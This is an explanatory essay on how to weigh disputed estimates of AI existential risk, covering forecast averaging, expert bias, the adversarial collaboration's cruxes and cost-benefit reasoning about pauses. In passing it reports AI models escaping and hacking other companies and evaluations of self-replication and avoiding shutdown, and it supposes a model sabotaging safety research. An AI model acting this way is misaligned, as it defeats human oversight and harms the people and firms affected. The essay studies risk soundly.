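The 23% therefore isn't the panel's probability of rapid progress, and readers who want an overall figure have to supply that probability themselves. If slow and rapid progress are the only two cases, the calculation is the same as for combining reference classes. A 30% chance of rapid progress gives a 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2% = 4.4% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100, and a 70% chance of rapid progress gives 7.6%.

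This figure stays between 2% and 10% whatever a reader believes about the speed of progress. Someone who is 90% sure of rapid progress gets 9.2%. A reader can reach 0.1% or 50% for the same event only by rejecting the panel's estimates of the danger.

The calculation leaves out the panel's moderate-progress scenario. With a 30% chance of rapid progress, 50% of moderate and 20% of slow, and an assumed 5% risk in the moderate case, the total risk is 5.9% instead of 4.4%. "Slow" also describes progress only up to 2030, so the slow case could include a world in which AGI arrives in 2045, and its 2% risk should already allow for that. Raising the 2% because AGI might come later would count that possibility twice.

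### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Advocates of urgent caution often suspect that experts who dismiss the danger have never studied it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested this by surveying 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Field asked the experts how well they knew several terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Only 21% knew it fairly well or better, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the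 variation in that opinion.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The survey only weakly supports this, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, so concern could produce the familiarity. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, but that doesn't show that learning the vocabulary would persuade sceptics. Respondents can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the term for this.

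Field's survey also included a small experiment that avoids the problem of cause and effect by randomly assigning participants one of four texts to read. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who warns about the danger, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that any of the texts caused the shift. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants may also have learned too little about the field from a few pages.

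Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, but roughly nine in ten did not take part. Those with an interest in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

The answers show less of a split than the public dispute does. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, because someone who hears the risk put at 50% on television but believes it is 3% may think it is exaggerated and still worth a researcher's time.

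### Ways of averaging estimates

The simplest way to combine expert estimates is to take the median, as the panel mostly does, but a median ignores how extreme the extreme answers are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the event's audience with 1,321 AI researchers who had estimated the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in 2023. The researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers. Either figure can accurately be reported as what the experts in that survey said.

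With only two estimates, the median and the mean are the same, but you can still choose between averaging the probabilities and averaging the odds. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. The plain average is about 10%. To average the odds, you take their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, their product is about 0.0003, and its square root is about 0.017, which converts to a probability of 1.7%.

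The plain average makes sense for someone who thinks one group is right but can't tell which. That person sees a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, and the average follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups have looked at the same evidence and erred in opposite directions, one doubling the odds too many times and the other halving them too many times. The best guess then lies between the two estimates, with the distance measured in doublings.

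The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the estimates are averaged before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups accept a finding with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their estimates rise to 43% and 0.36%, which have a plain average of 21.6%. But averaging the original estimates first gives 10%, which the finding then raises to 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.9% in either order.

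Each method gives great influence to one kind of extreme view. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the plain average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. If they had said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the other group believed. The plain average can't fall below 10% while half the weight is on 20%. The table shows how both results change with the weights.

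| Weight on the 20% estimate | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 18% | 13% |

For extinction, the plain average seems the better starting point, because most of the disagreement is over which picture of AI is right. But neither 10% nor 1.7% can be taken as the view of experts in general, because the organisers of that project chose people who disagreed and could have chosen a different number from each side.

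More opinions help only if the people who hold them make different mistakes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. Their answers are not equivalent to those of 241 more experts, because developers train their models on much of the same writing, including writing by people on both sides of this dispute. Human experts who all took their estimates from the same few essays would have the same problem.

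Choosing which forecasters to include can matter more than the formula for combining their forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with AI forecasting programs on questions with checkable answers. A team of the ten best programs was almost level with the professionals, 0.26 points behind per question, while a team of all 274 was 12 points behind. Nobody can pick the ten best forecasters of human extinction this way, so the weights have to rest on weaker evidence, such as forecasters' accuracy on related questions and the quality of the reasons they give.

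### When equally informed people disagree

Averaging assumes that a person should give weight to views they think mistaken. Philosophers dispute this, usually in the case of peers, meaning people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

In a well-known example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally reliable at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Nearly everyone agrees that both should become much less sure of their answers, even though one of them may have made no mistake. Christensen and Adam Elga think the same applies to harder questions. On their view, a peer's disagreement is as strong evidence that you have gone wrong as that the peer has, so you should move a long way towards the peer's view, perhaps halfway.

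Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence the two people started with. If one of them weighed it correctly and the other misread it, the first has a better reason for their conclusion, and splitting the difference would ignore that. Kelly holds that what a person should believe after a disagreement still depends partly on what the original evidence supports.

Kelly is right that a disagreement doesn't erase the evidence. But people who have misread the evidence feel just as sure as people who have read it correctly, so "stand by your view if you are right" is hard advice to follow. The advice is more useful when someone can point to a specific error. Suppose a reader who puts the risk at 3% meets an equally informed person who puts it at 30%. Without knowing why they differ, the reader might move to the geometric mean, about 10%. If the reader learns that the other person counted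 METR's assessment three times, the reader can reasonably stay much closer to 3%. The reader should be just as ready to move further toward 30% after finding an error of their own.

The dispute over AI also involves more linked questions than a dispute over a restaurant bill. Elga points out that people who disagree about a large moral or political question usually disagree about many related ones too, so neither regards the other as a peer. Field similarly found that respondents who expected AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that the risks were overstated. To each group, the other seems wrong about many related questions and so doesn't seem to deserve equal weight.

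But someone who trusts an opponent less because of those answers is using the disputed claims to judge who is qualified to dispute them. It is safer to judge people by standards both sides accept, such as whether they can state the opposing argument fairly and whether they have admitted past errors. Most readers are also not peers of Evan Hubinger or Arvind Narayanan, who know far more about AI, so Kelly's objection does little to justify ignoring both of them in favour of a private impression.

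### Money, careers and loyalty

AI companies earn more when customers think their models are powerful, and their shares are worth more when investors expect the models to become much more powerful soon. Many of their employees own shares. Chipmakers sell more if developers keep training larger models. All of them therefore gain if people believe progress will be fast and the dangers manageable, and they lose if governments stop development.

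Some critics say that companies also profit from talk of extinction, because it makes their products sound immensely powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That may be true of some statements. But if greed explains both a company's reassurances and its warnings, it can't help anyone decide which are true.

People who warn about AI have interests too. Safety organisations depend on donors who fear a catastrophe, and would lose money if the fear passed. A researcher who has spent ten years on alignment would find it painful to conclude that the problem was easy. On the other side, academics who have built a reputation on exposing hype would be embarrassed to have missed the most important technology of their lives, and researchers on the present harms of AI compete with safety researchers for grants and attention. These pressures can affect people who aren't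 lying, because people read more eagerly and check less carefully when they like an argument's conclusion.

Loyalty to a group has a similar effect even when no money is involved. Someone whose friends all call sceptics reckless, or all call worried people "doomers", will find it socially difficult to change sides, or even to admit that one of their own side's arguments is bad.

In the expert panel, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. If money strongly distorted views of progress, the industry staff should have stood out. Field's survey found much larger differences in views of danger. Asked to rate the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics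 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. Self-interest could explain this pattern, but so could differences in knowledge, or people choosing careers that fit views they already held.

### Who enters the field and who answers

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 students of machine learning think AI is seriously dangerous. Half of these go into safety research, along with 2% of the other 900. Safety research then has 50 worried researchers and 18 others, so 74% of the field thinks AI is dangerous, compared with 10% of the students, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Opinion at AI companies would be skewed the other way if people who fear the technology refuse to build it.

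Belief in the danger among a large majority of safety researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It is still some evidence, because some of these researchers have studied the problem for years and could have left the field if they had found nothing in it. A better test would follow people from before they enter the field and see which way their views change.

Audiences also select themselves. Before the public event, held at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience answered a slightly different question over two years later, which may explain some of the gap, but people who fear AI are also more likely to attend such an event.

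The panel's organisers checked for this kind of bias by looking for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has given much money and attention to AI risk. Under a broad definition that counted anyone working on AI safety, 14% of the people invited had such ties, compared with 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Giving each group its proper weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results of the early surveys. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group, for example if the economists who joined were more interested in AI than the economists who refused.

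The panel also received money from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. A sceptic might reasonably examine the survey more closely for that reason. But Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics about forecasts of AI catastrophe, co-wrote the white paper.

### Discounting a source and keeping the argument

When a person only states a belief, a motive for stating it should reduce the weight a reader gives it. Suppose a chief executive says that AI will do most AI research by 2028. Because the claim attracts investors, the executive might be 90% likely to make it if it is true and 60% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a reader's estimate from 30% to 39%. An equally informed outsider with nothing to gain might be 60% likely to make the claim if it is true and 20% likely if it is false. That ratio is 3, which would raise the same reader's estimate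 from 30% to 56%.

The executive's statement is weaker evidence than the outsider's, but it still supports the same conclusion. It would be evidence for the opposite only if executives were less likely to say such things when they were true than when they were false, yet many readers treat it that way. When Todd argued in a March 2025 article that AGI might arrive by 2030, many people accused him of falling for AI executives' hype. Progress since then has been faster than the article predicted.

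A statement made against the speaker's own interest deserves more trust, at least as a sign of sincerity. Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he resigned. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) mentions a report that Marcus Williams, who works at OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An employee gains little from saying this about the employer's main product, so Williams probably believes it. But people can sincerely believe an estimate that is far too high, and colleagues with the same information give much lower ones.

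Arguments need different treatment from expert opinion, because a reader can check them without trusting anyone. If a chipmaker's chief executive argues that customers will punish unsafe AI companies, the reader can look at whether customers left the companies whose models escaped. The speaker's motive matters mainly because it may lead them to leave things out. A man selling a used car may truthfully say that the tyres are new and not mention the gearbox. The sensible response is to accept what he says about the tyres and ask someone else about the gearbox.

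A dispute over one of the panel's surveys shows the difference. In February 2026 the institute published the panel's forecasts of when AI would beat human superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views, and that the full report differed greatly from the institute's summary. Good Judgment keeps the list from which the panel draws its superforecasters and would lose a good deal if AI made them unnecessary, which is a reason not to take its account on trust. But the complaint is about what a public report contains, so anyone can check it by comparing the report with the summary, whatever Good Judgment's interest.

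People usually notice their opponents' motives first. A reader who halves the weight of reassurance from a company employee with shares should also halve the weight of a warning from the director of a charity that depends on donations for AI safety, unless there is a specific reason to treat them differently. A reader who has already given a company's forecast less weight because the company profits from it has no reason to reduce that weight again when another commentator points out the same profit.

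## Finding the questions that would change minds

The 20% and 0.12% in the last section come from a project that tried to explain why worried and sceptical forecasters disagree, which averaging their estimates can't do. The project asked them which future events would change their minds. A question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute is called a crux.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Some critics thought the participants had not engaged enough with each other's arguments. So in April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds. It published the results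 as a report in 2024 and in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put that risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff suggested the first candidates for the concerned group.

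The choice of sceptics probably affected the result more than the funding did. The sceptics had already heard months of argument in the tournament and still gave estimates below 1%, so the organisers had in effect selected people whom such arguments don't persuade. Newcomers might change their views more.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with a member of the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read recommended essays and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

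The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously that spring, which they could have learned outside the discussions. The arguments therefore changed people's estimates even less than the medians suggest.

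Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched those the other group had written for itself. The participants therefore knew the arguments, though they may not have taken them seriously. Small changes of mind are also common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

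### What an answer is worth

The groups might instead have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe after a no, since a participant's current estimate has to equal the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each answer.

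Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far people should expect an answer to move their estimate of the risk. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that the answer to one question will be yes. A yes would lower their estimate by 18.8 points, to 6.2%, and a no would raise it by 4.7 points, to 29.7%. The expected movement is 0.20 × 18.8 + 0.80 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points.

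For comparison, if an infallible oracle revealed whether AI will cause a catastrophe, there is a 25% chance that this person's estimate would move by 75 points and a 75% chance that it would move by 25 points, for an average of 37.5 points. By this measure, the crux is worth a fifth as much as perfect knowledge.

Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If the old probability is *q* and the new one is *p*, the score for an answer is

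*p* × log(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

The value of information is the average of the scores for yes and no, weighted by the chance of each. With logarithms to base 10, the example scores 0.054 for a yes and 0.0025 for a no, giving a weighted average of 0.0127. The oracle would score 0.244, so on this measure the crux provides only about 5% of the value of perfect knowledge. The choice of scale can make the same question seem four times as useful.

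The example is about as informative as the project's real questions. The most informative question scored 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. The sceptics' figure is higher, even though their estimates would move by fewer percentage points, because someone whose estimate is 1% has much less uncertainty to remove.

Questions on several popular topics would not change minds. In data from the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic with the alias Eve puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and would keep it there after a wave of costly cyberattacks that relied on AI. The median member of each group would also keep the same forecast after learning whether the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government required tests before companies deployed AI.

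Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted five named alignment researchers. These questions are reasonable, because trusted people who change their minds have probably seen good evidence, but the questions don't specify what that evidence would be.

A very alarming event can also have a low value of information because it is so unlikely. If AI caused two large disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first, the median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they gave such disasters only about a 0.2% chance. The question is useful as a warning sign but is unlikely to settle the dispute.

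### Why the best crux closes only 5% of the gap

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. An answer can inform them both without bringing them closer. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table gives the estimates of the median pair, whose aliases are Blake and Yael.

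| Probability of existential catastrophe | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thinks a yes is 15% likely, and Yael thinks it is 31.5% likely. The geometric mean of their odds gives a combined probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, learning the answer would remove 5.35% of their disagreement. A no would bring them closer because Yael would worry less, but a yes would push them further apart because Yael's estimate would rise much more than Blake's.

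The improvement is so small for a general reason. Neither Blake nor Yael can expect their own estimate to move on average, so if they gave a yes the same probability, they could not expect the gap in points to shrink at all. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely a yes is, because then one of them is likely to be surprised.

An ideal crux is a question that people expect to be answered differently, though they agree on how each answer should change their estimate of the risk. Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Their whole disagreement is about whether that growth will happen, so finding out would remove nearly all of it.

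Nothing in the project came close to that. Even if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would be at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. And 2030 is early for a dispute about 2100. Several answers together might close more of the gap, but the organisers asked about each question separately, so nobody knows how much.

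The best crux can't resolve as a no until December 31, 2030. The escapes of summer 2026 make a yes look more likely, but they aren't enough, because a yes requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities.

Events do seem to have answered another of the project's questions, whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematics problems by 2030. The list included the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician proved with AI in November. The median sceptic had put the chance of a yes at 20% and the median concerned participant at 10%, so the sceptics came closer. But both groups had said that the answer would hardly change their estimates of extinction risk. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% given a yes and 23.75% given a no, while the sceptics' was 0.12% given a yes and 0.10% given a no. Participants spent at most ten minutes on this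 question, and a yes in 2026 may mean more than one in 2029. Still, anyone who now treats the proof as strong evidence about extinction disagrees with what both groups said in advance.

People are not very good at predicting their own reactions. The concerned group's median estimate after a yes to the question about two AI disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent an hour. They also often said that new policies would barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because policymakers were paying attention. Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would be more worried, eight less worried and four unmoved.

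### Nearer agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of disasters caused by AI over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The table shows the median probability that at least one of them happens.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
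|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The periods don't add up to the last row because each figure is a separate median. The wider definition accounts for more of the convergence than the longer period does, so timing doesn't seem to be the main disagreement. For an existential catastrophe before 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of disasters before 2100, it was 4.6 times the sceptics'. Extending the period by nine centuries reduced that ratio only to 1.3.

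Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, robotics would progress slowly, and people would choose not to deploy some systems. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting over such periods, so these numbers are better evidence of how the participants think than of what will happen.

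Part of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought first of what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. One member of that group noticed that sceptics multiply the chances of each thing that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people multiply the chances of each thing that must go right for it to survive. This choice greatly affects the resulting estimate, as the earlier example with six steps at 80% showed.

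If these habits explain much of the gap, new test results will change minds slowly, because the two groups will disagree about what the results mean. The groups might learn more from arguing about which reference class to use, or how far to trust a long argument, than from another benchmark.

### What two rival teams agreed on

The joint essay by the "AI 2027" team and Narayanan and Kapoor began at a workshop in July 2025, where members of both teams looked for cruxes. They spent two days trying to find strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote a first draft, the others revised it until it expressed their views, and Asterisk published it in November.

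A year later, some of the shared predictions look accurate. The teams thought AI might match the best experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and by September 2026 models already had nearly perfect scores on FrontierMath. The teams also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that tests would often miss misaligned behaviour.

Other predictions look much too slow. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so that prediction was wrong if mathematics counts as science. Both teams also thought that strong AGI, which can do virtually everything people do but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. By November 2026, the "AI 2027" forecasters thought it might well arrive before 2028. So when opponents agree, they may be making the same mistake.

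In the part of the essay most useful for finding cruxes, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Readers can hold them to this, and few others in the dispute have said so plainly what would count against their views.

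A text that everyone has to approve also tends to be vague. Both teams expected that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before could confirm or refute that prediction, depending on what "dramatically" means. The prediction would have been a usable crux if it had included a number.

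### Mapping arguments by computer

Both of these methods need opponents willing to work together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) avoids this by using language models to analyse what people have already said in public. The models processed nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, and broke each guest's arguments about AI into premises. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition.

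The models then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found the premises on which each pair conflicted. Some conflicts would disappear if the speakers resolved a more basic one, so the table counts only the basic ones.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
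| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers mostly disagreed about what AI will do and why, and rarely about whether extinction would be bad. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks safety measures can keep pace with AI and that good AI systems will block bad ones, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, answers that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. Koçak and colleagues trace four other disagreements between the two men to a single question, whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. A reader who can't decide between them could start with that question.

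The map doesn't show how far either man would move if he turned out to be wrong about that forecast. It also depends heavily on the models' judgement, because 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the models had to supply. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later step in which the models labelled the conflicts. The main result is more believable because the adversarial collaboration, a very different method, also found that the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes.

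### Public debate

A public debate makes speakers answer objections in front of witnesses, so the audience can quickly learn which premises the speakers dispute. But it is a poor way to find out what would change the speakers' minds, because one who concedes a point midway and lowers an estimate from 10% to 6% will probably lose the audience's support. This is a good reason to prefer an exchange of letters, as Steven Pinker does, in which each side has time to check a claim.

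Vote totals before and after a debate are a poor measure of how many people it persuaded. If support for a motion falls from 60 people in a hundred to 57, three people may have changed their minds, or 23 may have moved against the motion and 20 towards it. Small shifts can also depend on how the organisers ask the question. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people read arguments for AI risk, and their estimates rose by an average of only 1.3% when they saw no counterarguments. Whether they answered with a slider, buttons or a text box significantly affected both their first estimates and how far they moved.

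### Testing a crux of your own

Suppose a reader puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 3% and is considering two questions about the next two years. The first is whether an independent evaluator will catch a leading model deliberately sabotaging safety research. The reader thinks this has a 10% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 12% if it did and lower it to 2% if it didn't. The second is whether AI will do most of the research at a leading company. The reader thinks this has a 50% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate to 4% if it did and lower it to 2% if it didn't.

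The expected movement is 0.10 × 9 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.8 points for the question about sabotage, but only 1 point for the question about research. The sabotage question therefore deserves more attention, even though the answer will probably be no.

The question's wording needs as much care as the numbers. One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it had sought power. Hacking counted as seeking power, and OpenAI's escaped models hacked other companies in 2026. If OpenAI ended the test and later put the same models back into use, a worried person could count that as a yes and a sceptic as a no. It is safer if an opponent helps word the question and both people say in advance which way each answer would move them.

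## Deciding what to do while the probability is disputed

A good crux may take years to resolve, and in the meantime companies keep training models and governments have to decide whether to stop them. Governments can make that decision without an agreed probability of catastrophe. A homeowner can buy a smoke alarm without knowing whether the chance of a fire this year is 0.2% or 0.4%, because the alarm is worth its price at either figure. People can likewise work out how high the risk from AI would have to be to justify a policy, and then ask whether they think it is higher than that.

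### The break-even point

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, *r* the share of that risk the measure removes, and *c* its cost as a fraction of everything the catastrophe would destroy. The measure reduces the expected loss by *p* × *r*, so it pays when

*p* × *r* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *r*

A measure that costs 0.5% of what is at stake and removes a tenth of the risk is worth taking if the risk is above 0.005 / 0.1, or 5%. If it cost a tenth as much, it would be worth taking if the risk were above 0.5%. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 20% should therefore disagree about the original measure but both support the lower-cost version. The table gives the break-even risk for other combinations.

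| Cost as a share of what is at stake | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | Never pays | 50% | 10% |

The cost and the stakes have to be in the same units. If the stakes are the lives of the 8.2 billion people now alive, 0.5% of them is 41 million, so a measure in the middle row is very expensive. Most regulation costs far less. Suppose outside audits of AI companies cost $10 billion a year for ten years. At about $10 million per life, a figure in the range US agencies use, the audits cost the equivalent of 10,000 lives, or about 0.00012% of the total. If they removed only 1% of the risk of extinction, they would be worth the money if that risk were above about 0.012%. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had a median estimate ten times as high.

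People argue much less about *r*, the share of the risk a measure would remove, than about *p*, the probability of extinction, although *r* is at least as uncertain. Someone who puts extinction at 90% because alignment looks nearly impossible may think audits would remove only a thousandth of that risk, or 0.09 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 5% but thinks audits would catch a fifth of the dangerous failures expects a reduction of one percentage point, and so has more reason to want audits.

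### Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting

The formula treats the decision as a single choice based on current information. But people can lift a pause that proves needless, whereas extinction is permanent. Katja Grace's comparison with a person on fire rests on this difference. Still, a pause could also do permanent harm if it let a dictatorship build superintelligence first.

Waiting has value when better evidence is on the way. Suppose a strict measure sacrifices 1% of the value at stake and cuts the risk by a fifth, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. A reader puts the risk at 3%, but expects research over the next two years to change that estimate to 12% (a 20% chance) or to 0.75% (an 80% chance). Acting now would lose 0.4% of the value at stake on average. Waiting, and acting only if the estimate rises to 12%, would gain an average of 0.20 × (2.4% − 1%), or 0.28%.

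That gain assumes the measure will work as well in two years as it does now. If companies have built so many data centres by then that it removes only 10% of the risk, the gain falls to 0.04%. Spending 0.02% of the stakes now on inspectors, legal powers and ways of tracking chips to keep the measure fully effective would keep the gain at 0.26%. So a person who thinks it is too early to slow AI down can have a strong reason to want governments to develop the ability to do so. None of this helps if the catastrophe happens before the evidence arrives.

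A measure can also create new risks. If a ban on large training runs sacrifices 0.5% of what is at stake and removes 30% of the risk, it breaks even when the risk is about 1.7%. If it also adds one percentage point of risk because a less careful developer takes the lead, it breaks even when the risk is 5%. A measure can also be worthwhile overall but divide the benefits and harms unfairly. People in countries without an AI company share the danger but get little of the profit, and a patient who dies before a delayed treatment arrives does not benefit from the lower risk.

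### Bostrom on the cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, because everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. He counts only existing people and assumes they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, then building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

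That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Delaying it requires a separate calculation. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.7% of everyone alive, and on Bostrom's assumptions a year's delay would deprive them of nearly everything they could have gained. If the risk is 20%, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points, or 3% of the total. If the risk is 1%, the delay has to remove about 70% of it. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

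The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only doubled the remaining 40 years, the break-even risk would be 50%. The figure depends even more on leaving out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had calculated that for a utilitarian, who counts everyone who might ever live, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Both calculations may be right, because they answer different moral questions. Averages also hide a conflict among people alive today, since an 80-year-old has little to lose from haste and perhaps centuries to gain, while a ten-year-old has time to wait.

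### Rules for choosing

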